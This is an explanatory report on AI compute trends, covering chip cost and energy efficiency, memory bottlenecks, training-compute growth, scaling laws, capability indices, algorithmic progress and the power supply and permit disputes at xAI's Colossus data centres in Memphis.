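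How much computing power a developer can afford depends on speed per dollar. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The result rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Performance here is operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

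Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, which accounted for nearly 80% of spending by the end of 2025. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence of a trend. Over a longer period, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar has grown 41% a year since 2007, doubling every two years.

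Profit margins also complicate the comparison. At the end of 2025 the best Blackwell version offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times. But Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, and Nvidia's at a selling price that includes a large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, computing would get cheaper without any technical progress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that for training, Blackwell offers only about 1.4 times the performance per dollar of advanced chips from the H100's generation.

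### Energy per calculation

In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of calculations a computer can do per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger found that since 2000 it had doubled only about every 2.6 years. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies efficiency by more than 80 and the new rate by about 14. The end of Dennard scaling caused the slowdown.

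AI chips are not clearly an exception to it. In the table, 16-bit speed per watt rose 5.4-fold from the V100 to the B200, doubling every 2.9 years. Epoch AI gives two conflicting figures for efficiency growth in leading AI chips, 40% a year, which would mean doubling in about two years, and a doubling every 2.7 years. It also estimates that the B200 does three times as much work per watt as the A100, released four years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, which supports the slower figure.

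Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of each year's best Nvidia chip rose much faster, doubling every 1.57 years at 16 bits, which happens to match Koomey's original figure. Their series starts in 2007, so it includes both the arrival of 16-bit hardware and the jump to matrix circuits. Formats shorter than 16 bits have saved more energy, which a 16-bit comparison leaves out. Even so, power per chip has kept rising, from 171 watts for Nvidia's first data-centre chip to 1,100 for the B300.

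### Whether Moore's law still holds

Nvidia's transistor counts have kept up with Moore's law if the whole package counts as one chip. The count per package rose from 21.1 billion in 2017 to 208 billion in 2024, doubling every 25 months. The count per die doubled every three years. Moore listed larger chips among the causes of growth, so adding silicon is consistent with his account, but a package of two dies needs twice the silicon, which adds to the cost.

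Progress in shrinking transistors has slowed more than one would infer from the number of transistors per package. TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. (The name no longer refers to the length of any part of the transistor.) TSMC claims that, compared with an improved version of its 3-nanometre process, the new process offers 10–15% more speed at the same power, or 25–30% less power at the same speed, and fits over 15% more transistors in the same area. At 15% per step, doubling the density would take five steps.

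In September 2022, Huang defended the prices of new graphics cards by saying that Moore's law was dead and that silicon wafers were getting more expensive. Days later Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the law was alive and well. Intel was aiming to put a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. Both men had a commercial interest in their claims, and they were also talking about different parts of the law, since Huang meant the cost of transistors and Gelsinger meant their number.

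Manufacturers do not publish what their chips cost to make, so the cost part of Moore's law is harder to check. At the prices in the table, buyers paid about $470 per billion transistors for the V100, $425 for the H100 at launch and between $145 and $190 for the B200. These figures suggest that costs changed little for years and then fell sharply, but the prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, and the fall came with hardly any change in the manufacturing process. The number of transistors per package is still growing at about Moore's pace, but it is uncertain whether this growth comes "at little extra cost", as the law requires.

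### Why peak speed misleads

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's adjustable numbers from memory. A model with 70 billion of these numbers, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 21 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

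Each number takes up one byte and needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In the time it takes to read one byte, the H100 could do about 590 operations, so with one user it runs at about a three-hundredth of its peak speed. Operators increase this by serving many users at once, so that each number read from memory is used for all of them. But each conversation also has its own working data, which takes up memory and has to be read too.

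Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory matters. It uses the H100's die and does arithmetic no faster, but it has more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80) and reads it faster (4.8 terabytes per second). According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, it runs a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Faster reading explains a factor of 1.4, and the rest probably comes from the extra capacity, which leaves room to serve more users at once. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database still counts an H200 as exactly one H100-equivalent, because it compares chips by peak 8-bit speed.

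The problem has grown with each generation, because arithmetic speed has increased faster than memory bandwidth. From the V100 to the B200, the number of bytes a chip can read per 16-bit matrix operation halved. Rubin partly reverses this. According to Nvidia's January 2026 announcement, it has 1.6 times the B200's transistors and 2.75 times its memory bandwidth.

Large models also have to be split across chips, which exchange partial results at every step, so slow links leave the chips idle. Nvidia's NVL72 systems connect 72 Blackwell chips closely enough to work almost as one machine. SemiAnalysis found that such a system with B300-generation chips ran up to 65 times as fast as a well-tuned H100 setup in the same 8-bit format, although each chip's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.3 times as high. The largest ratios tend to appear at response speeds that the H100 setup can barely reach.

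The gain also depends heavily on the model. Nvidia claims that the same system does up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as a server of eight H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in eight H200s, which probably explains much of the difference. Nvidia's claim of up to 30 times more for Rubin over Blackwell applies to one model at one response speed, so it is a poor guide to the average gain.

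AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, depend even more on memory. SemiAnalysis describes their traffic as many turns with long inputs, most of which the system has already processed. If there is enough memory to keep the earlier results, the chips don't have to calculate them again. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index that takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI combined the index with sales data and estimated that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for running agents therefore rose about 1.8-fold per unit of peak speed, growth that a count of FLOP/s alone would have missed. The result of such an index depends, however, on which workload it assumes.

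AI agents, which complete tasks by themselves, also need computing that AI chips do not supply, because they run programs, search files and call other software between steps. David Patterson, a chip designer at Google, said at the AI Infra Summit in September 2026 that the push for such agents is raising demand for ordinary processors (Saxena, 2026, *How Shifts in Computing from AI Are Changing Chip Architectures*).

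## Frontier training runs: how computing power becomes capability

AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Its training run is the largest of known size, according to Epoch AI. Training compute grew a billionfold between the two models, in under thirteen years. At the pace of Moore's law, that growth would have taken sixty years.

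| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Growth per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 5.7-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.4-fold |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.0-fold |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models from OpenAI. The company published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to calculate its training compute. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are rougher because outsiders estimated them.

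Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was only 4.2-fold a year, because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020. Epoch AI also earlier estimated that growth at the frontier since 2018 was nearer to fourfold, so the rate depends somewhat on where the series starts.

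### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the run for the ten largest models of their time, starting in 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| More chips | 1.69 | 0.76 |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 0.61 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.87 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 2.06 |

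The product falls short of the measured growth because many models lack one or more of the figures. For the models with all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the measured rate. Developers may also be using a larger share of their chips' peak speed. That share rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data on it, which would bring the product to 4.0. The split therefore explains a fourfold trend since 2018 fairly well, but not the fivefold trend since 2020.

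Faster chips accounted for a little over a quarter of the doublings. Their speed doubled every two years, much as it did in Nvidia's best chips. If the series starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, presumably because the longer period includes the arrival of matrix circuits.

Splitting the growth into spending and computation per dollar gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in computation per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold, although the two rates cover different periods. On these figures, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the doublings.

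Lengthening training runs cannot add to compute growth for much longer. A developer that spends many months on one run finishes with outdated chips and methods, and a competitor that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worth extending at about nine months, and that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster.

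### What scaling laws predict

In pre-training, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss cannot fall to zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

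L = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. Running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, as in inference. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so it needed

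6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hoffmann's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Most of the avoidable loss comes from too little training text. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The loss would have been 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 1.96. At that ratio, a run with about 40% of the compute would have matched GPT-3's loss. These numbers are illustrative, because the constants come from DeepMind's data rather than OpenAI's.

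OpenAI chose such a large model because of a 2020 scaling law, in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the company concluded that most additional compute should go into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites work that traced the error in the 2020 law to small test models, an incomplete parameter count and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

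The 2022 formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 30% of the avoidable loss. Developers can use such formulas to estimate the loss of a very expensive run from small runs, but not how useful the model will be. They cannot infer from a drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.96 whether the model can now find a bug in a program. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it far more useful without making pre-training more efficient.

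### What reinforcement learning and reasoning changed

Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into uses that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not cover. After pre-training, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make successful approaches more likely. This produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

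Those steps use inference compute, about 2*N* FLOP per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 200-token answer takes about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes 51 times as much. A developer can now improve answers by using more compute on each question, as well as by training a larger model.

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold saving in training compute on certain science and mathematics tests. Outsiders can say little about how this gain grows with further spending because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

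### Two measures of capability

Researchers who want to compare models by what they can do have to use test results, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty (not the number of tokens here), and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that fit all the results best. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, as long as other models link their tests.

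The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with newer data. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The two models were 0.84 apart in the original units, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points.

A single score hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The index also does not measure speed or price, and its benchmarks are skewed towards mathematics and reasoning.

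The time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives models software tasks for which it has human completion times and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with their capability scale (R² = 0.85). By their fit, each additional ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%.

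According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues date the speed-up to April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or from about 8 ECI points to 16. Their detection method is not very reliable, since on average it reported a speed-up 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, from doubling every seven months to about every four, which makes a false alarm less likely.

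### Dividing the gain among chips, spending and algorithms

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the 14 to 16 points a year might come from each cause. It assumes that ECI rises by a fixed number of points (the slope) for each e-fold increase in training compute, meaning growth by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The yearly gain is then the slope times the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The calculation also assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises ECI as much as an equal gain in compute.

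Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points per e-fold and assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The second column of the table uses a lower slope from Ho and colleagues. All the values in the table are calculated from figures like these and are not published results.

| Source of growth | Points a year at slope 6.5 | Points a year at slope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips (1.41-fold) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
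| More chips and longer runs (3.55-fold) | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| All training compute (5-fold) | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (3-fold) | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Compute and efficiency together | 17.6 | 10.8 |

The higher slope gives a total above the observed 14 to 16 points, and it probably overstates the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by regressing ECI on the logarithm of compute across models, and they mention no correction for release date. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so such a regression attributes some of the progress in methods to compute. Adding algorithmic efficiency then counts that progress twice.

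Ho and colleagues warn of this bias. For their main estimate they compared only models from the same family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average slope of 0.168 units per e-fold, or about 4 ECI points. The history of the index also suggests a slope below 6.5. At that slope, growth in compute alone should have raised the frontier by 9 to 10 points a year before April 2024, but it rose about 8.

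At the lower slope, the table leaves 3 to 5 points a year unexplained. Ho and colleagues have no such gap because they estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which adds 7 points a year. This does not confirm their slope, since they calculate efficiency as the progress that growth in compute does not explain. The evidence for the lower slope is also limited, because it comes from twelve models from one company, and the slopes of the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. But the lower slope is still the better starting point because it avoids the known bias. It would also make the condition for self-sustaining acceleration harder to meet in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

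Faster chips contribute little at either slope, accounting for 1.4 to 2.2 points a year, or roughly a tenth to a sixth of the observed rise. If the calculation uses computation per dollar instead of chip speed, hardware contributes 1.6 to 2.6 points and growth in training budgets contributes 5 to 8.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho lists central estimates from threefold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess, which includes training after pre-training, is tenfold, and he gives an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and 50-fold.

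One common way to estimate gains in training efficiency is to find models of similar capability and measure how fast their training compute falls. With few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. The two companies were probably using different methods at the same time.

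These efficiency estimates also include the effect of better data. Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At a tenfold gain each year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, but the two models' designs do not differ enough to explain that. Some of the gain must come from the training text, which developers now filter heavily and partly generate with other models.

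Training a model on another model's output, known as distillation, can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of its larger teacher with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms actually comes from compute used on a different model.

### Algorithms that need scale

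Gundlach and colleagues give a more fundamental reason why compute and algorithms are hard to separate. They ran experiments to try to reproduce the 2024 study's finding that pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

First, the researchers took a small modern model and removed improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of normalising the numbers inside the network. Most of these improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older type of network, gave a combined gain of a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap.

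They then compared two types of network at several sizes. The LSTM, the earlier standard, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the run.

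Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable model in 2023. They multiplied the gains as follows:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a factor of 352.
- The switch from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's gives 3.7.
- Everything else gives 2.6.

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two switches account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms, and both produce larger gains in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over roughly the same period may be only about 20-fold, less than Moore's law gives in ten years.

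The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps buying more compute and uses it to train ever larger Transformers with the same methods. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM of the same size, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. The direction of the finding is more credible than its size. The two switches kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the curves by 25% either way.

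If the finding is right, the efficiency row in the table above depends partly on the compute rows, and some of its points would disappear if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this loss might be avoidable. Because runs were getting larger, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for different ones.

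### A better model from a smaller run

GPT-5 shows that capability can rise while training compute falls. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. In the data of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, or about 13 ECI points, which is nearly a year's progress at the frontier.

GPT-4.5 was a very large model without reasoning training, whereas GPT-5 reasons before it answers. OpenAI got more from reinforcement learning and inference compute than it had from a larger pre-training run, so the model with the most training compute is not always the best. Compute still mattered, because GPT-5 used more of it per answer and OpenAI also needed it for the experiments behind the model.

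Outsiders know much less about the models that followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues wrote that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure whether the largest runs of 2026 still follow the fivefold trend.

Company spending is a rough substitute for data on the compute used in training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. But that money also pays for inference and experiments, and the share that goes to final training runs can be small. In 2024, final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute.

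## Colossus in Memphis: what the largest data centres need and what could stop the growth

Training runs can keep growing only if developers find buildings, cooling and electricity for the chips. Elon Musk's company xAI has built two of the world's largest data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It got them running quickly by generating its own power, which led to a long dispute over permits.

### From a disused factory to more than a gigawatt

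xAI began work on Colossus 1 in the spring of 2024, in a former Electrolux appliance factory. The usual claim is that it filled the building with 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 122 days, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang called "superhuman", according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The chronology in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements, roughly agrees. It has 131 days between the first visible work on 24 April and 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September. Starting with an existing building saved time.

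The later figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from Epoch AI's overview of the largest sites. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to that.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power, MW | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 | $5.3 billion |
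| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 | $10.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | – |

xAI started clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the first chips running there less than eight months later. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion.

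The chip counts are fairly reliable because the company has disclosed them. The costs are less reliable because Epoch AI evidently calculates them from power. They come to about $38 million per megawatt in every row, and also at other companies' sites with quite different chips.

### The turbines

Utilities told xAI that it would take years to get its first chips running on grid power. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the power supply at both sites, the company brought in mobile gas generators instead. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts to Colossus 1, and a second substation has probably doubled that since.

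xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said that they had no permits. In July 2025 the county health department approved 15, as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025) reported. Lawyers for the NAACP appealed against the approval, and people in the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby had been complaining about the air for months. xAI removed the other 20 turbines.

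Colossus 2 had no grid power as of May 2026. Its electricity comes from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen a site across the state line to get faster approval. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats turbines on trailers as mobile and lets them run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, when the plant had 46 turbines by the regulator's count. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, and by October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say the plant could emit over 5,000 tons of smog-causing nitrogen oxides a year.

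The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that the data centre matters to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reported. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

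An injunction could shut down most of the largest data centre in the world, because xAI has told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In August the company said it would replace the turbines with a larger plant that has permits, but *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that this could take at least a year.

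### Musk's chips, Anthropic's models

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. Musk had often attacked Anthropic in public. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said he was willing to lease the site because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

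The terms became public when SpaceX filed to sell shares on the stock market. According to Cleanview's summary of the filing, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. According to the trade publication Capacity, Musk also reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

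The full fee is $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter. The quarterly fee is over a third of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The annual fee is more than the estimated cost of building Colossus 1, but the agreement also covers some capacity at Colossus 2. Ordinary data-centre leases had recently cost $1.5–2 million per megawatt a year, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. At that rate, 300 megawatts would cost at most $600 million a year. Most of the difference presumably pays for the chips, which tenants in ordinary leases supply themselves.

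Anthropic now uses all or part of the world's two largest data centres by power, Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle, but owns neither. Counting what each AI company has built would therefore badly underestimate Anthropic's computing power. The count could also go out of date within a quarter, because the notice period is 90 days.

### Seven months and ten months

When Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, it took the record for computing capacity at a single site from a Google data centre with about 80,000. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record since. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of 10 months for the power record.

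Capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. Capacity doubles every 7 months, or 1.71 times a year, while power doubles every 10 months, or 1.20 times a year. The remaining 0.51 doublings a year must come from capacity per watt, which doubles about every 23 months. Larger power supplies account for 70% of the growth in the record and better chips for 30%.

The Memphis sites show a somewhat slower improvement. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,175 in June 2026. That is 1.6 times as many after 21 months, or a doubling every 30 months. Some difference is to be expected, because the record series mixes several companies' chips. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses chips of its own design, has 818,000 H100-equivalents and uses 1,037 megawatts. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 and uses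 only 824 megawatts.

Epoch AI fitted the 7-month doubling trend to only ten record-holders. When it varied their sizes and dates at random within the likely errors, its estimates of annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold.

Colossus 2's latest size is almost exactly on the trend, but the record may now grow little for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back towards the trend. Epoch AI later lowered the Cedar Rapids site's projected size from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million in October, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The fitted trend implies about 4.5 million by then.

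### How fast the world total grows

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 now has capacity equal to 7% of that total. Huawei's Horinger site in China has about 7% of the capacity that Colossus 2 had in June.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. In October it found a slower rate for the capacity added each quarter, which had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. These quarterly additions had grown about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT.

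Epoch AI derived both the January and October figures from the computing power sold each quarter, although the January one sounds like a measure of all the computing power in existence and the October one like a measure of new chips. They differ mainly in the period they cover. For example, if sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, the total growth would be 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5-fold, an average of 3.3-fold a year. The two figures are consistent, but the October one is the better guide to the present. The January average also starts when Epoch AI had data only for Nvidia. It added data for Google from 2023 and for other designers from 2024, which may have inflated the early growth a little.

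If sales keep growing by the same factor each year, the total stock eventually grows by that factor too. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes longer to slow, because the stock still includes what was sold in the faster period. The two rates are now nearly equal, since total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. Buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had produced no recorded revenue by July. Shipments of Google's chips show no slowdown. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and a tenth of the computing power that all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

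The largest site's computing power cannot keep growing 3.3-fold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, because the site's share of the total would rise by about a third every year until it reached 100%. Growth at the largest site must therefore slow eventually, unless world sales speed up again. Developers could still run larger training jobs by linking several sites, which Epoch AI describes as uncommon so far and demonstrated only below the largest scale.

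### What could slow the building

**Electricity.** Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The time it takes to get electricity to one place is a bigger difficulty than the total amount needed. Cleanview puts the wait for a grid connection at more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, a regional grid in the eastern United States.

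Developers can avoid the wait by generating power on site, and the Memphis figures show why they will pay to do so. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to spend about $2 billion on mobile gas turbines, and it committed $925 million to other turbines through 2029. The total is about a fifth of what Anthropic pays in one year. Even with fuel included, this power costs SpaceX far less than leaving the chips idle. Many developers have reached the same conclusion. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest new proposals would generate all their power off the grid, and that the power capacity proposed in the first half of 2026 kept up with the record level of 2025.

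But demand for this way around the grid is growing, and the wait for some large gas turbines now exceeds five years too, according to a report by Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory. Over the next few years, electricity supply therefore seems more likely to delay data centres and raise their cost than to set a fixed limit on their growth.

**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. The manufacturer mounts several of these stacks right beside the processor on a shared base, a step known as advanced packaging. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, rather than of processor dies, had limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Smaller transistors do not directly relieve either shortage. Demand for memory is also likely to grow faster than demand for arithmetic,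 because agents and very large models need so much memory.

**Local opposition.** Opponents of Colossus 1 can claim some success, since xAI removed most of its turbines and got permits for the rest. But it did so once grid power was available, and the site's computing capacity kept growing. At Colossus 2, the number of turbines rose from 46 to 69 in the six months after the NAACP sued, and IT power rose from about 490 megawatts to 946. The pending injunction could change this, as could a final judgment that other courts follow. Developers that use trailer-mounted turbines to avoid waiting for a permit would then have to plan for the wait.

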